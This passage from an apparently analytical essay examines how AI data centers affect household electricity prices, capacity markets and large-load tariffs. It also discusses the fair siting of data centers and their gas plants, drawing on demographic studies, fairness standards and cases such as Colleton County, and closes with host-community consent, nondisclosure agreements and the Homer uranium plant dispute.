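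Watten and colleagues conclude that growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average customer's rates by 6 percent. They calculate this from the estimate for the whole decade, but the estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and would imply a cut of about 3 percent. Because the highway plan never changes, their method can compare a state only with others in its region, not with its own past. A state with many highway miles for its population may differ from its neighbors in other ways that affect power prices. Without the highway data, the estimated effect is close to zero, and the effect on year-to-year price changes is zero with either method. They suggest that savings take time to appear, which is possible, but the results would look the same if there were no effect.

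Other economists have found increases. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an MIT research center, linked the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to utilities' prices and investments. It found that residential rates rose by 2.1 percent and average rates by 2.7 percent. The effect was concentrated among utilities with private shareholders, whose rates rose by 5.6 percent, and smaller where data centers led to fuller use of the existing system.

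NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates* summarizes a University of Southern California (USC) study of wholesale prices from 2020 to 2025 and retail prices from 2015 to 2025. A member of the study team wrote the brief for NCEA, a think tank that works in partnership with USC's business school. Across 55 price zones in four regional markets, wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour, or about a third of a cent per kWh, in the year after a data center opened. Doubling a utility's data center capacity was associated with only a 0.62 percent increase in residential prices, or less than $1 a month. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which may be less able to protect themselves from market prices, and not at utilities with private shareholders. Meeks and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps partly because the MIT paper measured data center arrivals while the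 USC study measured growth in capacity.

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (2026), university economists Alvarez, Argente and colleagues studied US counties from 1995 to 2020. They predicted data center growth from each county's distance to fiber-optic hubs and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. Electricity prices rose more in counties with more data center growth. When they compared only counties within the same state, the estimate shrank by about nine-tenths and was no longer statistically significant. The original result may have reflected other differences between states. But a utility usually charges the same rates across many counties, so comparing neighboring counties would also miss an increase that reached both.

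Estimates for households range from a cut of several percent to an increase of about 2 percent. Either way, data centers explain little of the rise in American bills up to 2024. California added few data centers from 2021 to 2024, yet its average prices rose by nearly 40 percent, largely because of wildfire costs. The findings on wholesale and retail prices are compatible because a retail price includes the fixed cost of plants and wires, so a household can pay more for energy while paying less for wires.

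### Why the next years may differ

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Wiser treats PJM as the exception to the rule that growth lowered prices. Its capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the next three auctions cleared between $325 and $334, and would have cleared higher without temporary price caps.

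Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the first jump to growth in demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules and the closure of power plants. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of capacity charges in the last four auctions. Power Magazine points out that customers will not pay all of these charges, because some utilities supply their own power or buy it under contract. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, so much of the increase had not reached household bills by the end of 2024, when most of the studies stop.

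The past may be a poor guide to future prices for several other reasons. Up to 2024, many grids had spare capacity, and new plants often cost less than the old average. Watten and colleagues warn that a shortage of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled permits could now make new supply more expensive than old. If the expected demand doesn't arrive, utilities will have to spread the cost of the new plants over fewer kWh. In a brief on their study, Watten and colleagues add that it covers a period of fairly modest construction and may not apply to the much larger sites companies are building for AI. The price trend may already have reversed. Berkeley Lab found that national retail prices rose 2.5 percent faster than inflation in 2025, as Storrow (2026) reported in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*.

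In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulated which power plants would have run each hour without data centers. Up to late 2025, data centers had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price in Texas, where companies were building new supply quickly. In the region that includes Virginia, they had added about $5, an increase of more than 10 percent. Nationally, the increase was 2 to 6 percent. By 2028 it could reach 20 percent with moderate construction, or 50 percent if owners build every data center they have proposed and run them all at full power, which the economists consider highly unlikely. Energy makes up about half of the retail price, so a 20 percent wholesale increase would add about 10 percent to household rates once utilities passed it on.

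*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if all 371 announced data-center projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, were running by 2030. The researchers, from Oregon State University and a US national laboratory, first used a model to find the cheapest mix of new power plants and transmission lines, then calculated market prices and each customer group's share of the transmission costs. In their main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. Wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. The total increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which past year's weather is used. Companies may cancel many of the projects, so these figures are not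 forecasts, and prices are very sensitive to how many are built. With three-quarters of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase falls from 1.12 cents to 0.76.

### Why a price rise usually wrongs nobody

Economists call an effect on outsiders that works only through market prices a pecuniary externality. The extra $50 million in the worked example is one. The usual view is that such effects, unlike pollution, wrong nobody. A household owns the electricity it has paid for, but it has no right to buy next year's at this year's price. Such a right would in effect let it stop other people from buying, and its own purchases raise prices for its neighbors in the same way.

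When the price of electricity rises, sellers gain some of what buyers lose, whereas exhaust that damages a child's lungs gives nobody healthier lungs. Kay and colleagues estimated that in the regions with competitive markets, data centers raised what buyers, including the data centers themselves, paid for power by about $15 billion from 2021 to September 2025. About $9.4 billion of that covered the cost of producing more power, and the other $5.6 billion was extra profit for power plant owners. That profit gives companies a reason to build new plants, which bring the price back down.

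Anyone who rejects this view has to accept that if a data center owes households money whenever it raises their bills, they owe it money whenever it lowers them. By the EPRI estimate, households would then have been in debt to the data center for a decade, which few people would accept.

These arguments work well for ordinary goods, but electricity differs from them in three ways that might matter.

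Most households are captive customers, because they cannot choose another utility and cannot easily do without power. This gives them a claim on the state, which granted the utility its monopoly and took on the job of keeping its rates fair. They can demand that the regulator justify each charge on the bill, which a shopper can't demand of a supermarket. But being captive doesn't give them a complaint against other electricity buyers, because the freedom to switch would not protect them from higher prices. Texans can choose among competing retailers, yet a higher wholesale price reaches all of them.

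**Necessities.** The usual view fails when a price rise pushes people below what they need and the buyer's own use is far less urgent. If a rich buyer bids up the price of bread in a famine to feed racehorses, the people who go hungry have a complaint, even though the buyer harmed them only through the price. An extra $16 a month won't push most households below what they need, but it might do so to one that already keeps the heating off to pay for food. That household has a strong claim to help, but it would have the same claim if wildfire repairs or a gas shortage had raised its bill. Its need is therefore mainly a reason for public support with bills, and only in extreme cases a complaint against the data center.

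**Costs that regulators assign.** The most important difference is that regulators, rather than a market, assigned the $167 million in the worked example, so it is not a pecuniary externality. The utility built equipment for one customer, and a public body decided that other customers would pay for part of it. Households can object to that without having a right to a given price, just as a restaurant guest can object to paying for the next table's dinner.

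When a utility builds a substation for one data center and spreads the cost across all its customers, the others are subsidizing the data center, and the regulator needs a reason for the subsidy that they could accept. One reasonable defense is that utilities have always spread the cost of growth, and people in old neighborhoods helped pay for lines to new suburbs. But those customers were numerous and similar, and most of them benefited from the same practice at some point. A data center is a single customer that may use as much power as a city, and the utility can often identify the substation it built for that customer.

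Capacity auctions fall between the two. They have buyers, sellers and a price, but PJM decides how much to buy from its own forecasts. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the market monitor calculated that forecasts of data centers nobody had yet built or firmly committed to raised one auction's prices by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised them by only 4 percent. Households that pay the larger increase do so because PJM's rule counts possible buyers as real ones, not because a rival buyer outbid them.

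The argument that high prices attract new supply is also weak in PJM for now. The latest auction produced $16.4 billion in charges but brought in only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded plants, about 0.4 percent of what PJM bought. According to New Jersey's investigation, investors hesitate because they don't know how much data center demand will appear or how PJM will change its rules. While that uncertainty lasts, households pay scarcity prices without getting the plants that would end the shortage. Their complaint is more against PJM and the regulators that approve its rules than against any single data center.

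### What large-load tariffs can and cannot do

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms for very big customers. Beer and colleagues counted 38 new tariffs from 2018 to 2026, 30 of them in the last two years. Most are meant to enforce the rule of cost causation.

Regulators don't apply that rule strictly to households. A farmhouse at the end of a long line usually pays the same rate as an apartment in town, although it costs far more to serve. The justification is that everybody needs power and some people could not afford its full cost. That reason doesn't apply to a data center owner, so it is consistent for regulators to relax the rule for farmhouses and hold data centers to it.

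The tariffs work best on equipment that a utility builds for one customer. The regulator can require a data center's owner to pay for its substation at the start. Protecting other customers is harder if the data center closes early. Suppose $250 million of the $400 million in the worked example pays for plants and lines that the utility will pay off over thirty years. If the data center closes after five years, the other customers face an extra 2.5 cents per kWh. Many tariffs therefore set a minimum payment, a long contract and a fee for leaving early. They may also require collateral, because a subsidiary with no assets of its own may be unable to pay the exit fee.

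Utilities have a fairly good record of assigning past costs to the customers who caused them. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and AEI's *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills* reports that the state legislature's auditors found electricity rates there charged data centers appropriately for the costs they caused. E3 did the underlying study for the auditors and later wrote the industry-funded review that cites it, so the study and the review are not independent evidence. E3 also found that Amazon data centers in four utility territories each paid an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. These findings concern how utilities divided costs among their customers, and they don't rule out the possibility that data centers raised market prices.

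The cost of shared equipment is harder to assign. If five data centers and a growing suburb together overload a regional line, each can say that the line would have held without the others. Regulators usually divide the cost by each customer's use at peak times, but that formula can charge customers far more or less than the costs they cause. In the Texas model, the new transmission that the data centers require costs $2.7 billion a year, and the standard formula charges them only about $820 million of it. The increase for households under that formula is 1.64 cents. It would be 1.87 cents if the data centers paid none of the transmission cost and 1.12 cents if they paid all of it. The remaining 1.12 cents comes from wholesale prices, so dividing transmission costs differently cannot remove it.

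Charging the data center for the extra $50 million is hard to justify by cost causation, because every buyer causes a market price equally. If the price rose because total demand went from 10 TWh to 12, it would fall again if either the data center left or the older customers cut their use by 2 TWh. Charging only the data center assumes that earlier customers have a stronger claim to cheap power. People sometimes accept such claims, for instance to water from a river, but nobody has established one for electricity, and it would count against every new school and factory too.

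Regulators can avoid the problem by having data centers supply new power for their own use. Bowring proposes that data centers contract for their own power plants, and that PJM hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts for those that can't. In his view, this is the only way for the companies to keep their promise to protect consumers from price increases. Households would then pay for the capacity they need, and not for capacity forecast for data centers that haven't been built.

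Federal policy was still unsettled at the end of 2026. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale markets, ordered grid operators to show that they can keep infrastructure costs from shifting to regular ratepayers (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026, *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*). Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for the grid operator PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation, because it thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals in November,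 some of which include rules for customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Building new power plants for data centers can limit the rise in ratepayers' bills while harming people who live nearby. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants beside the data centers in their model, the price increase for Texas households fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh. The model placed 26.9 gigawatts of gas plants at 44 of the 51 grid locations where data centers connect. Millions of ratepayers would save a little on each bill, but people living near those plants would breathe the exhaust.

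## Who bears the burdens and what a fair share would be

Whether it is fair for the neighbors of a data center or its gas plant to bear these burdens depends partly on who they are. In the United States, the people who live beside waste dumps are disproportionately poor and Black or Hispanic. The evidence so far only partly supports the many critics who expect the same pattern around data centers.

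### Who lives near American data centers

In *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) matched 5,105 existing and announced data center campuses to census tracts, which are neighborhood-sized areas. They then used 2020 population figures to compare these tracts with the rest of the country.

| Average for census tracts | Data center opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned for 2026–2030 | No data center |
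|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | about $85,700 |
| Share in poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Rural share | 8% | 22% | 41% | about 22% |

Tracts with planned data centers have about a fifth the population density of tracts without any, as well as higher incomes and less poverty. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that data centers, unlike many other unwanted facilities, are not systematically sited in poorer or less white areas. The income figures support this conclusion in every period. On race, it fits the planned data centers better than the existing ones. Tracts where data centers opened from 2010 to 2023 were 50 percent white, compared with 58 percent elsewhere, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

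Owners will not build everything they have announced. If they did, data centers would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, more than three times what the consulting firm McKinsey projects. The figures for planned sites are therefore most useful for showing where companies will ask for permits.

Other researchers have found more people of color near data centers. *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) studied 550 data centers that appear in EPA records because an environmental law applies to them, just under a tenth of the US total. About 4 million people live within a mile of these sites. Their neighborhoods have a larger share of people of color than the national median, and more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot. Among these neighborhoods, those with the most people of color tend to have the dirtiest air. Low income had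 no clear link with pollution nationally, but it was linked with nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot when Hampton and Nost compared neighborhoods with others in the same state.

Hampton and Nost's pollution figures cover all sources, including traffic and factories, so they show that these data centers operate where the air is bad, but not how much the data centers contributed. Some news coverage has also overstated the result. Mahoney reported in *After a white town rejected a data center* that the communities closest to data centers are "overwhelmingly" non-white, but Hampton and Nost used that word for the most polluted neighborhoods in their sample.

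The nonprofit Front and Centered examined 81 data centers in Washington State. More than half were in the census tracts with the highest proportions of people of color, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*. Nearly half were in tracts that scored 7 or higher on the state's map of environmental health risks. The map sorts tracts into ten equal groups, and about 40 percent of all tracts score that high, so data centers were only somewhat overrepresented in those tracts.

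These studies conflict less than they seem to. Hampton and Nost looked at existing sites, and their finding on race agrees with the national figures for data centers that opened before 2024. The shift toward whiter and more sparsely populated places appears mainly in planned data centers. The pattern in a single state can also differ from the national average. In Grant County, Washington, a rural area where data centers use 37 percent of the energy, 45 percent of residents are Hispanic.

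The studies also measure different things. A census tract shows where a data center is, and a one-mile circle shows who lives near it, but neither shows who breathes the exhaust from its power supply. At Southaven, where researchers tracked the pollution from the turbines, about three-quarters of the people in the hotspot were Black.

A data center in a thinly populated area burdens fewer people with noise and exhaust, but each of them bears as much as a city resident would. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues add that small counties probably have fewer planners and lawyers to negotiate with a large company. They also attribute about 97 percent of the projected growth in pollution damage to the amount of construction and 3 percent to changes in location. They go too far in inferring from this that steering data centers elsewhere would do little to reduce the total, since they measured only the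 shifts that companies already plan, and the local air pollution damage from a unit of electricity varies more than fourfold between US regions. Moving data centers would also change who bears the damage, even if the total stayed the same.

### Four standards for a fair share

Suppose a planner has to choose a site for one data center with its own gas turbines. Everyone in the chosen community would breathe an extra 0.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter. The planner has three options:

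- A rich suburb has 20,000 residents and no industry. Its air contains 7 micrograms of fine particles, and many residents use AI at work and own shares in technology companies.
- A poor district has 10,000 residents, a refinery and a truck depot. Its air contains 10 micrograms, already above the national limit of 9.
- A nearly empty rural county has 300 residents with modest incomes and no industry. Its air contains 5 micrograms, and its households rely on wells.

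A planner who only wanted to harm as few people as possible would choose the rural county. If it were unavailable, the planner would choose the poor district, because it has half as many people as the suburb. Many would find choosing the poor district unfair, and the four standards below give different reasons why.

**Equal burdens.** Under this standard, every community should take its turn. New York City adopted rules of this kind in 1990 to spread unwanted public facilities across its boroughs. The district already has two industrial sites, so the data center should go to the suburb or the county. But if the planner counts facilities per resident, the county is the least fair choice, even though the data center would harm the fewest people there. If each hosted the data center, the county would have one facility for 300 people, the district one for every 3,333, and the suburb one for 20,000.

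**Priority to the worse off.** A loss matters more when it falls on someone who already has less. If the planner counts each district resident's loss three times and each rural resident's loss twice, the totals are 20,000 for the suburb, 30,000 for the district and 600 for the county, so the district moves from second choice to last. A stricter version ignores the totals and protects the worst-off person affected, and would put the data center in the suburb.

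One standard is a floor, a minimum of clean air, water and quiet that nobody should fall below. If the floor for air is the legal limit on fine particles, the district is ruled out. The suburb and the county both pass, unless cooling the data center would dry up household wells. The owner might avoid that by cooling with air, so this standard can change a project's design as well as its location. But fine particles also do harm below the legal limit, which a planner who looked only at the floor would ignore.

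**Burdens in proportion to benefits.** Those who gain most from AI should bear most of its burdens, which again favors building in the suburb. But if the site pays $3 million a year in local taxes, that is $150 per resident in the suburb and $10,000 per resident in the rural county. Counting this money as a benefit, along with use of the models, could make the county the fairest choice.

| Standard | Rich suburb | Poor, polluted district | Rural county |
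|---|---|---|---|
| Equal burdens per community | Suitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Equal burdens per resident | Best | Second | Last |
| Priority, weighted total | Second | Last | Best |
| Priority, worst-off person | Best | Last | Second |
| Floor | Suitable | Unsuitable | Suitable if the wells hold |
| In proportion to benefits | Best if only gains from AI count | Poor choice | Best if local taxes count |

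None of these standards makes the polluted district the best choice, so a planner can avoid it without deciding which theory of justice is right. Choosing between the suburb and the county is harder because the standards disagree. It seems reasonable to rule out any site that would push people below the floor, then weigh both how many people would be harmed and how badly off they are. This will often mean building in the countryside. But if every planner reasons this way, the same rural counties will be chosen repeatedly, so it becomes important to limit how many projects one place must accept.

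### Unfair outcomes and unfair siting

An unequal outcome can arise without an unfair decision. In *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?*, the legal scholar Been (1993) examined this problem for landfills, shelters and other facilities that society wants but neighbors don't. Officials often choose the neighborhood least able to protest. In 1984 a consulting firm advised California's waste board to keep incinerators at least five miles from middle- and upper-income neighborhoods, because residents there had better resources for opposing the projects.

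By 1993 several studies had found unwanted facilities concentrated in poor and minority areas. A national study from 1987 found that areas with one commercial hazardous waste facility had almost twice the share of people of color as areas with none. But most researchers had looked at who lived in these areas at the time of the study, not when officials chose the site. A dump might have opened in a mixed neighborhood and lowered house prices, and people with little money might then have moved in. In that case, the siting decision could have been fair even though the outcome was unequal.

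The same doubt applies to some of the data center evidence. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used the 2020 census for every site, so their figures for a data center that opened in 2012 describe the people who lived there eight years later. Their figures for planned sites avoid this problem because the census was taken before those data centers opened.

There are reasons to reform how facilities are sited even if housing markets can undo a fair distribution. Been argues that moving is expensive, so many wealthier families would stay, and that the evidence on whether such facilities lower house prices was mixed. Even a few years of fairer shares might be worth having. Governments also have their own duty to be fair, just as public schools may not discriminate merely because employers will do so later.

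A harder objection is that a neighborhood with a landfill may also have better parks or lower taxes than nearby ones, which could offset the burden. Been thinks that having to add up every public benefit and burden would stall reform. One alternative is to make each decision through a fair process, with extra protection for small groups that cannot find allies. The few hundred households around a data center are often such a group.

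Been lists seven theories of fair siting, including versions of equal burdens, priority and proportion to benefits. Two others concern the process. One forbids intentional discrimination. American courts require plaintiffs to prove such intent in constitutional claims, and neighborhoods had repeatedly failed to do so. The other requires officials to show "equal concern and respect" for all neighborhoods. One way to apply it is to ask whether officials would have given a richer or whiter community more notice, better information or more time.

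### From Jones County to Colleton County

In September 2025 the developer Eagle Rock Partners asked Jones County, Georgia, to rezone 634 acres for a data center, according to 41NBC's *Opposition to proposed Jones County data center continues to grow*. By December the company was seeking approval for an 859-acre, 1,000-megawatt project in Colleton County, South Carolina, where the Black share of the population is nearly twice that of Jones County. Residents there believed Black people were being expected to accept a project that white people had refused.

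Some facts complicate that account. Jones County never voted on the project. *Jones County data center halted after developers withdraw* (Warnke, 2025) reports that the company withdrew shortly before a planning meeting and gave no reason. Colleton County as a whole is not majority Black (about 34 percent of residents are Black, according to USAFacts), although Black churches near the site led much of the opposition. Colleton's council had already amended its rules for data centers in October, according to the local columnist Rauch in *ACE Basin data center fight takes shape*, so the company may have been preparing the project there before it left Jones County.

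The evidence of an unfair process is stronger than the evidence that the company chose Colleton because of its residents' race, which these events don't prove. The council's new rules let an appointed zoning board approve a data center in a rural area with a single vote. Many residents learned of the proposal about a week before they met in mid-December, and one pastor whose church is within sight of the land heard of it only when an activist called. Nolan reports in *ACE Basin Data Center Drama* that the council later replaced the zoning board's chairman, who opposed the project.

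Residents also had no way to judge the risk to their wells. In the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Proposed Data Center Campus in Colleton County* (2025), a letter to the board, lawyers for the objectors pointed out that the application gave neither the amount of water the site would use nor its source. The lawyers wrongly estimated that a 50-megawatt data center can use more than 530 million gallons a year, when the rate they cite gives about 37 million. They seem to have multiplied instead of dividing when converting liters to gallons. But the proposed site was twenty times larger, and at the same rate it would need about 740 million gallons a year, more than the 657 million that the nearby city of Walterboro uses. If the application had included a figure for water use, both sides could have checked their estimates against it.

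The same company's project in Twiggs County, Georgia, suggests that race was not the only reason for the haste. *Despite outcry, Twiggs skips review, approves data center* (The Macon Melody, 2025) reported that commissioners approved the project unanimously in September 2025, without a regional review, after the developer told them that a delay would end the project. Rural residents in both states had reason to complain that officials put speed ahead of answering their questions.

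Two Colleton County landowners sued in January 2026. *Residents Stopped a Data Center* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that in October the county settled and banned data centers from most of its share of the ACE Basin, a large wetland area that includes the proposed site. The neighbors were spared the data center despite the poor process. But a month earlier the council had changed its zoning to allow data centers farther north (WTMA, *Colleton County leaders OK zoning changes to allow data centers farther north*, 2026), and people there can now ask why they should bear the burden.

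Colleton County may also get a 2,200-megawatt gas plant. One of the two utilities planning it expects data centers to account for nearly 70 percent of its growth in demand. Colleton's residents could breathe the plant's exhaust while the data centers it powers pay property taxes to other counties. Nearly 20 percent of the residents live in poverty, according to Data USA's *Colleton County, SC*, which would count heavily against this arrangement under a standard that gives priority to the worse off.

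### Losses that nobody counts

Officials can weigh only the losses they know about, so they can leave out a person's loss even when nobody intends to ignore it. Recognition justice concerns whose losses they leave out.

State borders and missing monitors are two causes, and both were present in Southaven. Most people in the hotspot live across the border from the state that authorized the turbines, and no official monitor there measured nitrogen dioxide. Regulators could require a company to pay for monitors on both sides of any border its exhaust is likely to cross, a year before it starts its turbines.

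Hampton and Nost acknowledge that their national analysis may have "averaged" away poor communities that suffer from pollution near data centers. Missing records are another problem. Researchers in Washington State first had to compile their own list of data centers because no official one existed.

Calling a rural site "empty" can also leave people out. The Colleton land was a timber farm, but residents asked where their family cemeteries lay in relation to its boundaries. A map of houses and wetlands would not have shown why those graves mattered to them, so officials would have had to ask residents early enough for their answers to affect the plan.

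### Hosts abroad and mining communities

The demographic studies all cover only the United States, although American companies also build data centers abroad. If Google had gone ahead with its original plan in Cerrillos, Chile, the town would have lost groundwater, while many of the people who benefited would have lived far away.

How unfair that would have been depends on whom the town is compared with. A planner in Santiago might look for a richer municipality with more water. On the cosmopolitan view, that everyone in the world counts, the comparison would also include American suburbs whose residents use Google's services far more. Equal burdens and priority to the worse off can both give different answers depending on which comparison is used. The floor is easier to apply across borders because it requires no comparison between communities. A regulator in Chile or Arizona only has to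 ask whether the local aquifer could still supply the people who depend on it.

Mining communities are harder to include. Data centers contain large amounts of copper and other metals, but the zoning boards that review them do not consider the people who live beside the mines. Copper from the same mine also goes into cars and power lines. Data centers share responsibility only for the additional harm caused when their demand leads a mining company to produce more, and it is difficult to say how much of that responsibility belongs to any one building.

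The floor also helps with mining, because a mine that leaves its neighbors without safe water wrongs them whoever buys the metal. They can bring that complaint against the mining company and the government that licensed it without tracing where the metal goes. To hold a data center owner partly responsible, they would also need to know where its suppliers get their metal. The *Community-Centered AI Taxonomy for Data Centres*, from the Indian nonprofit Digital Empowerment Foundation, calls for mandatory disclosure of the resources, land and subsidies that AI infrastructure uses. Its list does not mention the origin of metals, which people beside a mine would most need to know.

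## Consent of host communities

Even if a planner chooses the fairest site for a data center, its neighbors can still complain that nobody asked them. Their consent would remove that complaint. Operating on a patient who has refused is assault, but a surgeon may perform the same operation if the patient agrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many philosophers describe this power to turn a wrong into a permitted act as a kind of moral "magic." Similarly, a household that agrees to live with a data center's noise has given up its complaint about that noise.

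Consent has this effect only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, chooses freely, is capable of deciding, and holds the right they are giving up. Consent also covers only what the person agreed to. For example, a family that accepts backup generators running ten hours a year hasn't accepted gas turbines running every night.

A project may sometimes be permissible without the host community's consent if enough is at stake. Its owner must then justify it to the neighbors on grounds other than their agreement.

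### What falls short of consent

Officials who consult residents ask for their views but make the decision themselves. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from a human rights institute, criticizes companies for using consultation to gather information without sharing power. A resident's refusal at a hearing may persuade the council but does not bind it.

Acceptance is even weaker evidence of consent. People may stop protesting because they have lost, or stay in a noisy house because moving is expensive.

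A council vote gives a data center project legal authority, but it doesn't mean that residents who oppose the project have consented to it. Governments could do very little if they needed everyone's consent. For example, changes to traffic rules affect how many people die on the roads, but hardly anyone thinks that each citizen has to approve them. A council can therefore have the right to approve a data center that some residents oppose.

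Company representatives sometimes argue that residents would have agreed if they had understood the benefits. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. According to Fox's *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* (2014), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that it could bind a person as actual consent does. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a limited role for it by separating the concern that people have the final say over their own affairs from the concern that what happens to them fits their own commitments. Doctors treating an unconscious patient can respect only the second, so they ask what the patient would have wanted. Residents of a town can answer for themselves, so a guess about their answer is a poor reason for not asking them.

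### Secret agreements

Many residents first hear of a data center after their officials have agreed not to discuss it. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states for *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025). In most cases, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. Elected officials from five counties told NBC that, because of these agreements, they couldn't tell residents what they knew. NDAs often cover even the name of the company that will use the building, according to *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals*, a brief from the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group.

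The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, spent part of 2026 looking for contracts between local governments and data center developers. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, an FAS article, says that developers and officials often negotiate these contracts behind closed doors under nondisclosure agreements. It says that most of the agreements were public and that some came only through records requests. *Before Breaking Ground*, a later FAS report, compares ten agreements and says that nine came through such requests. By either account, a resident would have needed time and some expertise to find them all.

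Some contracts keep information secret even after a project is approved. In DeKalb, Illinois, building plans are confidential, and the city must let the company review public records requests and redact or withhold documents. El Paso, Texas, may inspect its site once a year, with a company escort. Water utilities and environmental advocates told FAS that they lacked standard reports from each data center, so they couldn't compare its actual use with what the owner had promised.

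Dan Diorio of the industry's Data Center Coalition says in TechTarget's *Communities call for transparency in AI data center deals* that NDAs protect competitive advantages and proprietary data. A company that is still comparing sites may have a fair reason to hide its plans from rivals and land speculators, but that reason is much weaker once it has chosen a site and asked for a permit. Officials could sign NDAs that expire several months before the first public vote, which would keep the site search confidential and still give residents time to study the project.

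One legal standard for informed consent in medicine requires doctors to tell patients whatever a reasonable patient would want to know. Similarly, a reasonable neighbor would want to know who will run the data center, how much water it will draw on the hottest day, what will power it, how loud it will be at the nearest house, and what taxes it will pay. The application in Colleton County left out water use, so residents could not have given informed consent even by a unanimous vote.

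In April 2025, after Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, had signed a nondisclosure agreement, a news report identified Meta as the likely company behind a data center there. Meta confirmed this eight months later and said it was honored to join the community. Wisconsin Watch reported a resident's reply: "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this." A defender of the city said it had been as open as it could, and for months nobody knew whether the project would go ahead. But that uncertainty was a reason to tell residents early, while they could still influence the result.

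Information before approval matters more for a town than for most patients, because a town that has signed a contract often can't withdraw its consent as a patient usually can. DeKalb's agreement exempts the site from later local ordinances unless the developer chooses to follow them. If the fans are louder than expected, the city can't simply pass a stricter noise rule and apply it there.

### Whether poor communities can refuse

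Coercion invalidates consent, and philosophers usually define it as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. A company that offers jobs to a poor town makes no such threat, since the town can refuse and stay as it was. Some critics think the town can still have too little freedom to give valid consent.

In the early 1990s, a consortium called Louisiana Energy Services wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant near Homer, in Claiborne Parish, Louisiana. In *Comments on the Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, the philosophers Wigley and Shrader-Frechette (1994) argued that residents were unlikely to be able to give valid consent, unless someone could show otherwise. They compared the residents' situation to that of a prisoner offered early release for joining a risky medical experiment, who probably can't consent freely because there are so few other ways to get out.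 They argued that a depressed economy can similarly leave people with no real alternative to dangerous but well-paid work. Parish residents earned about $5,800 a year per person, and the plant promised jobs paying $37,000. Unemployment was 8 percent, and twice as high for minorities as for white residents. The high school dropout rate was 47 percent, which in their view also cast doubt on whether residents could understand the risks.

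This argument is too broad. If poverty alone invalidates consent, poor people can't validly accept any hard or dangerous job, and nobody may offer them one. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a parallel case in which a rich patient whose only alternative is death can validly agree to a drug with terrible side effects. Having only one decent option therefore doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary. The point about schooling is also weak, because people with degrees misjudge statistical risks too, and a town can hire an independent expert to explain them.

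Opponents of this view also call it paternalistic. Payne complained in *Environmental justice* that environmentalists opposing a plant were denying good jobs and millions of dollars in tax revenue to one of the poorest parishes in Louisiana, where half the residents were Black. If regulators rejected the plant because they did not trust poor people to decide for themselves, they would leave residents poor and treat them like children. The law would also let a rich suburb accept a deal that it denied to the people who needed it most.

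The charge of paternalism fits the Homer case badly, because the nearest residents didn't want the plant and respecting a refusal isn't paternalistic. *Louisiana Energy Services*, a page by environmental justice campaigners, places the site between the settlements of Forest Grove and Center Springs, in a very poor community that was 97 percent Black. According to Reason's *Environmental Injustice*, a local group fought the plant for years and stopped it in 1997, a year after federal regulators had declared it safe. Payne treats the parish as a single person weighing jobs against risk, but many of the jobs would have gone to people who lived farther from the plant.

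The residents also complained that the project had been misdescribed to them. At a party in the Homer courthouse in 1989, which the consortium paid for, a US senator announced that the town would get a "chemical plant," as Turner recounts in an article for the environmental law group Earthjustice. Anyone who welcomed the project that day had not agreed to the plant the consortium was actually planning.

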